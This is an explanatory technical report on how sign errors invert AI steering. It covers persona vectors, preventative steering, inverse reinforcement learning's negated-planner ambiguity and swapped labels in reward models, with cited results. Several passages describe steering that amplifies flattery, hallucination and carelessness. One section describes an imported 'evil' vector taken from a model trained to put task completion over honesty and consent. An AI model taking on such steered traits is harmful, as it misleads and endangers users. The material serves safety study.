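A large weight can be as misleading as a negative one. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two conditions differ only in the first of two channels, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first because it helps cancel noise. Cancelling the noise raises the correlation with the correct labels from 0.83 to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could remove the wrong tissue.

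*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the same distinction to neural networks. In a simulation with two-dimensional activations, the concept lay along one axis and a distracting signal along another line. The trained classifier's weights deviated from the concept's axis because they filtered out the distracting signal, while the activation pattern matched the axis exactly.

Steering with the filter instead of the activation pattern can reverse the result. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two activations, and only x₂ affects how strongly the later layers express the trait. Adding the filter (2, −2) weakens the trait because it lowers x₂ by 2, whereas adding the activation pattern (1, 0.5) strengthens the trait because it raises x₂ by 0.5. Both directions are still oriented correctly as detectors, because the filter's inner product with the pattern is 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive.

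When the signal is a label such as "with the trait" or "without it", the activation pattern points along the difference between the two groups' average activations. Steering vectors are usually built from this difference, so they already avoid the problem that Haufe and colleagues described. But the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues found are also differences between averages. An activation pattern shows how a trait changes the activations, but steering depends on how changing the activations affects the trait.

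### Why the sign needs a causal test

Labels on texts that a model has read can determine which sign of a direction detects a trait, and more labels make the detector more accurate, but they cannot determine which sign pushes the model toward the trait. Two models could have identical activations up to the steered head but use its output in opposite ways, and the labelled texts would give the same vector for both. An engineer can settle the question by steering the model. An inverted steering vector is therefore a misread sign, because the evidence is available but a method that relies on detection alone does not use it.

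An engineer can test whether a direction pushes a model toward a trait by steering with small positive and negative coefficients on new prompts and labeling the outputs. Suppose steering strengthens the trait by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.1, so the measured average would have the wrong sign about 2% of the time. But if the effects follow a bell curve, steering still weakens the trait on about 42% of prompts, so the engineer needs to record the effect on each prompt as well as the average.

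She also needs to test more than one coefficient. Bas and Novak found that a behaviour usually became stronger at first as they raised the coefficient, then weaker as the text lost coherence. For most personas, the overall slope across coefficients from 1 to 20 was negative. If she tested only the upper part of that range, she could mistake a vector with the correct sign for an inverted one, reverse it, and have the wrong sign at the coefficients that work.

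The result of this test may not carry over to other prompts. Tan and colleagues built vectors with one kind of prompt and used them with others, including prompts with instructions to suppress the trait. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts tended to work with the others, but the effect was weaker on average, and for several traits it was fragile. A company that plans to steer a model under its own system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, would need to repeat the test with that prompt.

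## What happens when a persona is steered with the wrong sign?

A language model's persona is the character it shows in conversation, for example calm, flattering or careless. If developers steer it with the wrong sign, they strengthen a trait they wanted to remove or weaken one they wanted to keep. The damage can be much larger than the intended benefit, because chat models usually already show the wanted traits strongly and the unwanted ones weakly.

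### From a description to a vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as an automated way to turn a written description of a trait into a steering vector. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed their method for ten traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The traits were the two ends of each of psychology's "Big Five" personality dimensions, such as calm and nervous for neuroticism.

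A separate language model reads the description and writes five pairs of instructions for Qwen, each with one instruction to show the trait and one to suppress it. It also writes 40 questions that should bring out the trait and a guide for scoring the answers from 0 to 100. Qwen answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. As with other steering vectors, the persona vector is Qwen's average activations when it shows the trait minus its average activations when it doesn't. The researcher keeps the vector from the layer where steering works best and tests it on the other 20 questions.

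The same vector can monitor a persona, because its inner product with an answer's activations serves as a score for the trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tested this with a vector for altruism. Instructions to be altruistic raised both the inner product and the altruism rating that another language model gave the answers. But a vector that monitors a trait correctly can still steer the model in the wrong direction, as Torop and colleagues found with single attention heads.

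### Where a sign enters

| Choice | A mistake that reverses the result |
|---|---|
| Labels on the instructions | Someone files the "suppress" instructions under "show" |
| Order of subtraction | The code subtracts the average with the trait from the average without it |
| Name of the vector | A file called "neuroticism" contains the vector for calm |
| Steering coefficient | An engineer enters 1 instead of −1 |
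| Whether the trait is wanted | A developer takes a score for flattery to be a score for politeness |
| Stage | An engineer steers during training with the sign that is right after training |

An odd number of these mistakes inverts the result, while an even number cancels out.

Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the one written under the altruistic instruction scored at least 50 for altruism and the other scored below 50. This check would catch swapped instructions, because almost every pair would fail. But it comes before the subtraction, so it would miss any later mistake.

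Confused labels occur in practice. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain their answers at either an expert or an elementary level. Its printed instruction for elementary explanations first asks for a solution "at an expert review level", and only then describes one for a very young learner. The slip evidently did little harm, since the models trained toward elementary explanations did produce more elementary ones. *VSPO* also found that asking Qwen for expert explanations could make its answers more elementary than usual. A vector built from such answers without checking them could point the wrong way.

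A vector's name can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues used "verbosity vectors" to train models to write shorter answers, and the name doesn't show whether adding one makes answers longer or shorter.

In some systems, the model sets the sign. In one part of the work by Feng and colleagues, the model uses the conversation to predict a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each personality dimension before each reply. The system then steers with every coefficient larger than 0.5 in absolute value. Even if no engineer entered a wrong number, a model that interpreted a positive neuroticism coefficient as "more stable" would make a character more nervous whenever the goal was to calm the character down.

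### Preventative steering

Training a model on new data can strengthen unwanted traits. One remedy is to subtract a trait's vector when people use the model. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which instead adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards.

This works, in principle, because training changes a model's weights until its output matches the data. If the added vector already supplies the trait, the weights have less reason to learn it. As an idealized example, suppose the data show a trait at level 3 and the model starts at 0. Training settles when

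w + s = 3

where w is the level that the weights have learned and s is the level that steering supplies. When training ends, the engineer removes s and only w remains.

| Steering during training (s) | Trait left in the weights (w) |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| +3 | 0 |
| −3 | 6 |

A developer who subtracted the vector during training because the trait is bad would double the trait. If she chose the right sign but forgot to remove the vector afterwards, the model would still show the trait at level 3. Real training is less exact, since a single vector won't match everything the model learns from the data. But the example shows why the right sign depends on the stage. To reduce a trait, a developer adds its vector during training or subtracts it during use.

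### How far each sign moves a trait

Feng and colleagues steered each of ten traits with coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2. GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers, and models from Anthropic and Google gave very similar scores. For six changes a developer might want, the table compares a coefficient of the right sign with one of the same size and the wrong sign.

| Intended change | Score without steering | Right sign | Wrong sign |
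|---|---|---|---|
| Less careless | 2.8 | 0.7 | 83.8 |
| Less nervous | 13.0 | 6.6 | 45.6 |
| Less self-interested | 7.7 | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| Calmer | 96.1 | 96.6 | 54.8 |
| More dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 68.9 |
| More compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 71.8 |

In every row, the wrong sign moves the score further than the right one. For carelessness, the right sign gains 2.1 points and the wrong sign loses 81, so if all points count equally, a developer should steer only if she is at least 97.5% sure of the sign. Self-interest is the mildest case, and Feng and colleagues attribute its resistance to the model's safety training.

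Steering with the right sign can raise many other traits only a little. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) audited 53 traits in two open models, with coefficients from 0 to 2.5. A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points at the largest coefficient. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10. An intractable trait also started below 70 but barely responded, or the model would not produce the examples needed to build its vector.

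In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable and 29 were natural. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or ethical, were natural in both models. Zeng and colleagues therefore propose treating persona vectors as a map of what training has made normal, left dormant or suppressed, rather than as sliders that move a trait smoothly up or down.

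The audit did not include negative coefficients, so it does not show how far a natural trait would fall under the wrong sign. Calm and dependable behave like natural traits in the table above, and both fell by more than 20 points.

The traits that responded most were mainly ones a developer would want to remove, including exaggeration, hallucination (making up facts) and flattery. Bas and Novak found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering raised hallucination scores more than 60 points above what a written instruction achieved.

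The riskiest case in the audit is a vector for "evil". The researchers could not build one from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil examples, so they used a publicly available variant that others had trained to prioritize finishing a task over honesty and consent. When they added this vector to the original model, the average evil score reached 61.6 out of 100. The model still refused in some cases, because its written reasoning identified where the answer was heading and then changed course. A developer might import such a vector to subtract it, and a wrong sign would then produce the behaviour she was trying to prevent.

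All these results come from deliberate tests, so they show how much a wrong sign could change, but not how often developers apply one by accident.

### Opposite, absence or damaged text

A low score for a trait does not show whether the opposite trait has replaced it. An answer that scores 0 for "outgoing" could express shyness, or it could have nothing to do with company. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs a scale that runs from shy to outgoing.

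Feng and colleagues turned the items of a standard personality questionnaire into everyday scenarios and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the steered model's answers from 1 to 5. For nine of the ten vectors, the rating changed roughly linearly as the coefficient went from −1 to 2. Adding the "outgoing" vector while subtracting the "compassionate" one kept the model sociable but made it less agreeable. Over this range, then, subtracting a vector moves a model toward the opposite trait, though the model may still end up far from it. Subtracting "compassionate" once still left a compassion score of 71.8.

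The opposite of a trait depends on the instructions used to build its vector. Sun and Zhang contrasted altruism with putting one's own interests first, so subtracting that vector should produce selfishness. They contrasted forgiveness with accountability, boundaries and healthy scepticism, so subtracting the forgiveness vector should produce caution rather than a desire for revenge.

Sun and Zhang also checked whether steering changes what a model does as well as how it sounds. They had Qwen 2.5-7B play six games from experimental economics. In the Dictator Game, it received $100 and decided how much to give another player, who had no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with a steering coefficient of 3.

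Subtracting the altruism vector had a smaller and less regular effect. The model became slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but at more negative coefficients its offers rose again in both the Dictator Game and the Ultimatum Game. Even a selfish player may have reason to offer more in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, but that reason is absent in the Dictator Game.

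Meanwhile, the model's explanations sounded selfish. At −3, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer in the Dictator Game, versus 0.2 without steering. Someone who read only the explanations would have missed the change in the offers.

Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so that moving away from one does not lead to the other. The model may also have had little room to become more selfish, since its ratings without any instruction were already close to those under selfish instructions. This second explanation would fit the results of Feng and colleagues, where subtraction had large effects on traits that started high.

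A third possibility is that steering damages the model's output. At large coefficients of either sign, the model's stated reasoning sometimes contradicted its choice, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Bas and Novak used only positive coefficients, yet their steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers to written instructions. Incoherent text is therefore a sign of too much steering, but only weak evidence of its direction.

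The model's words and actions conflicted most clearly when it was steered with the forgiveness vector. Adding the vector raised forgiveness ratings in all the games, but the model made less forgiving choices in several of them, including those where another player had broken its trust. With a large coefficient, the model spoke of rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30 as a careful first step. Without steering, the model tended more to sympathize with the other player and consider what it might gain by investing.

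A developer who wants forgiving choices therefore needs a negative coefficient, even though a positive one produces more forgiving language. The study covers one small model, and a single language model gave all the ratings. Even so, it gives developers a reason to test the sign on the behaviour they want to change rather than on a description of it.

### Side effects on other traits

Persona vectors for different traits often point in similar directions. Feng and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the vectors for calm and dependable, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The similarity was −0.71 for calm and careless, and 0.60 for nervous and careless. A mistake in steering one trait can therefore affect others.

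They measured this by steering with the "nervous" vector alone:

| Coefficient | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

A developer who meant to make the model less nervous but used the wrong sign would make it more nervous and also more careless. Not all traits are linked this way. When Feng and colleagues held the "outgoing" vector fixed and varied the "compassionate" one, the score for being outgoing changed by no more than 1.2 points.

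A safety test may not expose the mistake. Without steering, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. Adding the "careless" vector raised this to 29.1%, while adding the "nervous" one lowered it to 21.1%. With about 500 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences could partly be chance, but a model made nervous by mistake would still have looked no less safe.

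A trait can come out weak even when its vector has the right sign. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when each was steered alone, although both coefficients were positive. An engineer who sees a trait disappear from such a combination should test its vector alone before reversing it.

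### When training makes the steering permanent

Ordinary steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an engineer can undo a mistake by changing the coefficient. Vector-steered policy optimization, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses steering to train the model and then discards the vector. For each question, the model writes several answers with different coefficients, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer receives the reward

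r = (reward for correctness) + a·β

where β is the coefficient used for that answer and a is a weight that the developer chooses. Training then makes the unsteered model more likely to write the answers with above-average rewards.

The second term rewards the coefficient regardless of the text's style. If the vector pointed the wrong way, answers with a positive β would show less of the wanted trait but still earn the higher reward.

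Shrinking a does not remove this risk. The method subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If all five answers are equally correct and a = 1, the results are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. If a = 0.01, the differences in reward shrink a hundredfold, but so does the standard deviation, so the results are the same. Only the sign of a matters in such a group, and a negative a flips the signs of the results.

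Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained Qwen3-4B toward both ends of one dimension, expert and elementary explanations. They tested the trained models without steering on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects:

| Model | Expertise of explanations (0–100) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.3 | 44.0% |
| Trained toward expert | 64.3 | 75.4% |
| Trained toward elementary | 12.4 | 73.7% |

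In both cases, the change of style remained after the vector was removed. It is reasonable to infer that the effect of an accidental wrong sign would also persist in the weights, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Accuracy would have been a poor way to detect the mistake, since it rose by about 30 points with either sign.

The mistake might also grow during training. Zhang and colleagues applied the same "expert" vector to copies of the model saved at different stages, and the later copies gave more expert answers. If a reversed vector behaved similarly, the training examples would show the wrong style more strongly at each stage. Setting the coefficient to zero would no longer help, and the developer would have to return to an earlier copy or retrain the model.

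The reward for correctness can sometimes keep training on course when the vector is reversed. In another experiment, the questions came with a misleading suggestion, and the wanted behaviour was to reason independently instead of agreeing, so the style affected whether the answer was right. Suppose the vector is reversed, so that the answer with β = 0.3 agrees with the suggestion and is wrong, while the one with β = −0.3 is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 for correctness and a wrong one 0, the total rewards are 0.3a and 1 − 0.3a respectively. The correct answer earns more when a is below about 1.67, and training then favours independent reasoning despite the reversed vector.

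Correctness provides no such protection for expertise, confidence or friendliness, because an answer can be correct in either style. A developer would have to read some of the model's unsteered answers after the first few training steps to see which way its style was moving.

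## Can behaviour show whether an agent is maximizing or minimizing?

An observer has to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, whereas a reader can see in the text whether a model's explanations have become more expert. Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses an agent's behaviour to estimate its reward function, which measures how good each outcome is for the agent. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published application. Google Maps used it to learn travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24%.

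We can infer travellers' preferences from their routes only if they mostly choose routes that suit them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that, without this assumption, behaviour cannot distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible.

### The negated pair

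An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the policy as the result of two hidden parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, and it turns R into the policy p(R), which is all an observer sees.

They define the negated planner, −p, by

−p(R) = p(−R)

so −p handles any reward function as p would handle its negative. If p picks the best option, −p picks the worst. Applying −p to the negated reward function gives

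(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The planner-reward pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same policy. If the planner also takes account of the environment, the two pairs still produce the same policy in each environment, so observing the agent in new situations cannot show which pair describes it.

Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. This could be because she maximizes and values tea at 2, water at 0 and coffee at −1, or because she minimizes and values tea at −2, water at 0 and coffee at 1.

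| Options | Maximizer who likes tea | Minimizer who likes coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | Tea (2 against −1) | Tea (−2 against 1) |
| Coffee or water | Water (0 against −1) | Water (0 against 1) |
| Water here, or tea after a walk that changes the value by 3 | Water (0 against 2 − 3 = −1) | Water (0 against −2 + 3 = 1) |

Both explanations predict every choice she will ever make, but the difference between them matters when someone separates the reward function from the planner. An assistant that copied her behaviour would bring her tea under either explanation, but one that maximized the second reward function would bring coffee.

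Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, since a planner could ignore its reward function and choose tea anyway. Of these compatible reward functions, the negated one is the worst to give an optimizer.

### Why the usual ambiguities do less harm

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, knew that behaviour does not fully determine a reward function. Two of the ambiguities are harmless, because adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change how it ranks outcomes.

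Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which changes preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. An engineer may multiply the reward function by a positive number. She may also move reward between different possible results of an action, provided the action's expected reward stays the same. Finally, she may apply "potential shaping":

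R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. When γ is close to 1, whatever Φ adds or subtracts when the agent enters a state is nearly cancelled when it leaves, so no route gains an advantage. The list excludes negation because the multiplier must be positive.

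Other ambiguities matter, but more observation can remove them. If a café only offers tea and coffee, the woman's choices don't show how she ranks water until somebody offers her some. The negated pair also matters, because it reverses the whole ranking, but no new menu can expose it. The algebra is the same as when a hidden variable is recovered with a minus sign and an unknown weight cancels that sign. Here the planner takes the place of the weight.

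### Does simplicity favour one explanation?

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of simplicity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation does not help determine the sign. Adding a short instruction that negates both parts turns a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), so the lengths of their shortest programs differ by at most a small constant.

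A small difference in length can still make a large difference in probability. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the negation adds 10 bits, the shorter explanation is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, and most people would act on odds like that. Watching the agent for longer doesn't change the odds, since both explanations predict the same behaviour.

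The difficulty is that the choice of programming language decides which explanation is shorter. Negating a pair twice restores the original, so either pair can be the one that needs the extra instruction. A language whose basic operation is to find the largest number favours maximizers, and one built for engineers who minimize costs favours minimizers. The tea drinker shows how little there is to choose between them. Since added constants are harmless, we can write her two explanations without any minus signs:

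maximize: tea 3, water 1, coffee 0

minimize: tea 0, water 2, coffee 3

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that complexity depends on the description language, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A researcher could choose one that favours maximizers, but her choice would then contain a hidden assumption that people are rational.

Simplicity does rule out many mixed explanations. If someone makes choices in 20 unrelated areas of life, the sign could be positive or negative in each, which gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. An explanation in which she plans well for drinks and trains but against her own preferences for shoes needs extra bits to list the exceptions. A preference for short programs therefore favours the two explanations that use the same sign in every area, which leaves only one sign to settle. But it also counts against true exceptions, such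 as a person who orders the right drink every day but chooses the wrong pension.

The argument doesn't undermine physicists' reliance on simplicity, although they also have a free choice of sign. They could call electrons positive and protons negative, and every prediction would stay the same. That choice is harmless because nobody takes the charge out of the theory and maximizes it. The sign matters in inverse reinforcement learning because the reward function is separated from the planner that produced the behaviour, usually to give it to a better planner.

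Armstrong and Mindermann also make a broader, less secure conjecture that any reasonable account of a person's wishes and biases is more complex than some absurd ones. Once the policy is known, an absurd explanation can be very short, such as a planner that follows the policy paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. They cite the intricacy of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them. But a complicated account could still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. The argument about the sign does not depend on this conjecture.

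### Assuming noisy rationality

Most researchers fix the sign by assuming that people tend to choose better options more often than worse ones. The common version is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after choosing a if it acts as well as possible from then on. The coefficient β measures how reliably the agent picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always picks the best.

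With β = 0.5, the woman who values tea 3 points above coffee chooses it with probability 82%. Her choices reveal only the product 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is also (−0.5) × (−3). The model settles the matter by requiring β to be positive. (In decisions with later consequences, the negated planner also expects to choose badly later, so a negative β alone would not reproduce it.)

According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designer chooses β in most current Bayesian methods for estimating the reward function. The paper's experiments suggest that a value slightly too low does less damage than one slightly too high. For a one-off choice, either mistake changes only the scale of the inferred reward function, as long as β stays positive.

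Economists make the same assumption. Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, the branch of economics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. Both fields treat people as maximizers whose choices look partly random to an outside observer. In newer work on games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also relies on some of the players being approximately optimal.

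The assumption inverts the result when people are consistently mistaken. Suppose a driver wants to arrive quickly and takes the motorway on 80% of his trips, wrongly believing it to be faster than the back road. If travel time is the only thing in the model, the inferred value of the faster route minus that of the slower one is

log(0.2/0.8)/β = −1.39/β

which is negative. The model concludes that he likes long journeys, and a navigation system that maximized this reward function would look for the slowest route. More trips would only make the estimate more precise. This is a misread sign, since the driver's reaction to a traffic report could have exposed the mistake.

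### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

Skalse and Abate proved how far a real planner can differ from the assumed one before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable, even with unlimited data. They required the inferred reward function to lead to the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed planner | Real planners that still give the same best policies | Real planners that still give the same ranking of policies |
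|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that makes the best actions the most likely in every situation and never rules an action out | Only Boltzmann-rational ones, with any positive β |
| Perfectly rational | None that differs from the assumption | None, even if the assumption is true |

A negated planner fails both standards, because it makes the best actions the least likely. The first standard tolerates a lot of other irrationality, but part of the inferred ranking can still be reversed. Suppose the woman's true values are again 2 for tea, 0 for water and −1 for coffee, but she sometimes orders coffee out of habit. When all three are on offer, she picks tea 50% of the time, coffee 30% and water 20%. With β = 1 and water set to zero, the inferred values are 0.92 for tea and 0.41 for coffee. Tea is correctly ranked first, but if the café runs out of it, an assistant using these values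 will bring her coffee, which she likes least. This is consistent with the theorem, because its guarantee covers only the environment in which she made the observed choices.

The condition is also strict because it must hold in every situation. The driver on the motorway violates it, and so does a chess beginner whose most common move in some position is a blunder. A single violation removes the guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily reverse anything else.

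In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how wrong the inferred reward function was, not only whether it was wrong. They found that even a slightly wrong discount factor or model of how actions lead to outcomes can produce very large errors. For example, if a smoker thinks little about the distant future but is assumed to be patient, the inferred reward function may imply that he hardly minds getting ill.

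More realistic models of human planning can reduce such errors. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which errors in the inferred reward function shrank as the model of the person became more accurate. Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data, but this is very difficult in practice. One way is to watch people in tasks where the reward is known, such as games with cash prizes, and then use the learned planner to interpret their other choices. This method fixes the sign only because the researcher assumes that the players want the cash and plan the same way elsewhere.

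### Charity towards beliefs and desires

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem when they asked how anyone could interpret a complete stranger. W. V. Quine advised translators to suspect their own translation when it made speakers say startlingly false things. *A New Approach to Charity* describes how Donald Davidson developed this idea into a requirement that interpreters assume a speaker is largely rational and has mostly true beliefs.

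Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* stresses that she has no direct access to Karl's mental life or to the meanings of his expressions. Lewis proposed several principles to guide her, including rationalization and charity. Under rationalization, she should attribute beliefs and desires to Karl such that his behaviour serves his desires. Under charity, she should attribute to him the beliefs and desires that she would have had in his place.

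Rationalization rules out the negated planner, but it does not determine the sign of Karl's desires on its own. If he reaches for the tea, he may want tea and know where it is, or he may want coffee and have confused the two pots. Either way, he is acting rationally on his beliefs. The interpreter must also apply charity to his beliefs before she can conclude that he wants tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite goals lead a rational player to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens, which only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has four tens. The reward functions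 for these two goals are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

If we could read Alice's reasoning as a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. Brains don't have named variables, so an observer would have to establish which brain activity represents winning before they could determine whether Alice is trying to win or lose. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards would remove the doubt about her beliefs, but we would still have to assume she is rational to infer her goal.

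McGinn (1986) rejects the claim that interpretation requires charity. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, he argues that if Davidson were right, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise, which he considers absurd. If McGinn is right that people can be massively mistaken, an interpreter who relies on charity could invert such a person's desires. Charity can still be a good anchor in practice, as a majority of annotators usually is, even if it does not hold for everyone.

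Lewis later thought that he had posed the problem too individualistically. In his 1983 postscripts to "Radical Interpretation", he wrote that his original question would have been the right one if Karl were a unique being. Comparing Karl with other people can help an interpreter spot unusual desires. But negating everybody's planner and reward function at once leaves everyone's behaviour unchanged, so the interpreter still needs some other basis for deciding whether people in general are maximizing or minimizing.

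### Do people's own words settle it?

Asking a woman whether she prefers tea or coffee is not enough to establish her preference, because her answer is also an action, and the negated pair explains it too. If she wants coffee and always does what serves her wishes worst, she will tell the waiter "I'd like tea." Her answer distinguishes the two explanations only if the observer assumes that she means it.

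Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative" for assumptions like this, which favour one pair of planner and reward function over another that predicts the same behaviour. They suggest that people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being irrational.

In a later post, *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong explores the assumption that expressions of regret reveal what people want. In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. If we trust her words, she prefers the sword. But she might still be an anti-rational agent who wants the sword, would like to hide this, and fails completely at lying.

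This remaining doubt does not matter to someone choosing her next gift, because the sign of her preference for the sword is settled. It does matter to an observer who wants to infer her other wishes from her actions, because that requires knowing the sign of her planner. Armstrong suggests letting her do something that changes her chance of getting the sword. If she tries to get it and is pleased when she succeeds, she appears rational. She could still be rational about obtaining gifts and irrational about discussing them, but a planner split in this way is more complex. Over many varied trials, simplicity then favours the view that she is rational throughout.

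Trusting every expression of regret would also be a mistake. A boy may thank his grandmother for a jumper only out of politeness, and a system that believed him would try to get him more. Armstrong notes that simplicity becomes much less useful once expressions of regret are assumed to be reliable only in some contexts, because the observer then needs a complicated account of when to believe people. He suggests asking people which of their expressions of regret are genuine, but this requires also assuming that their answers are true.

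Armstrong points out in *Normative assumptions need not be complex* that the assumption can be simple even when the reward function it picks out is highly complex. If the only doubt is whether to negate someone's entire reward function, it would be enough to assume that she does not want to be burned. That assumption would not help explain the driver on the motorway, who also avoids fire but still takes the slower road.

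## When does wrong feedback invert a learned reward?

A reward model learns its sign from people's choices, so if too many of the recorded choices are wrong, it learns to score bad responses above good ones. The number of errors this takes depends largely on which comparisons are mislabeled.

### Fitting scores to choices

In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of human comparisons, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends on their hidden scores r:

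P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is again the sigmoid. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, by minimizing

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If people chose A over B in 90 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when the sigmoid of A's score minus B's score equals 0.9, so A's score ends up log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 above B's.

Now suppose a script exchanges the "chosen" and "rejected" columns. Since

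r(rejected) − r(chosen) = (−r(chosen)) − (−r(rejected))

the scores −r have exactly the same loss on the swapped data as r had on the original. If r was the best fit before, −r is the best fit now, and A ends up 2.2 below B. The network has no difficulty representing −r. As Puri and Prakash (2026) explain in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a reward model is a language model whose last layer multiplies the final activations by a list of weights, so reversing those weights reverses every score. A developer who watched only the training loss, or tested the model on comparisons from the same swapped file, would see nothing unusual.

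### Random swaps

More often, only some labels are wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability p, and each label is swapped with probability e, independently of the others. The dataset records a win for A if people preferred A and the label survived, or if they preferred B and it didn't:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

For a true rate of 0.9, the recorded rate and the fitted difference in scores are:

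| Share of labels swapped (e) | Recorded rate for A (q) | Fitted score of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | −0.66 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula explains the pattern:

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Swapping a fraction e of the labels multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e. The lead shrinks but stays positive if fewer than half of the labels are wrong, disappears at one half, and reverses above that.

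When the share of wrong labels, e, is below one half, more data can make up for the noise. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves an upper bound on its method's error that is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Matching the bound for perfect labels therefore takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons at e = 0.2, 25 times at e = 0.4 and 100 times at e = 0.45.

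When more than half of the labels are swapped, collecting more comparisons only increases certainty in the wrong direction. The comparisons alone can't show whether the swap rate is above or below one half, just as agreement between annotators can't show whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. If A is recorded as preferred in 34% of comparisons, people might prefer A 90% of the time with 70% of the labels swapped, or 10% of the time with 30% swapped. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the swap rate from the comparisons themselves, and accordingly notes that the rate is identifiable only below one half.

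### Methods that correct for swaps

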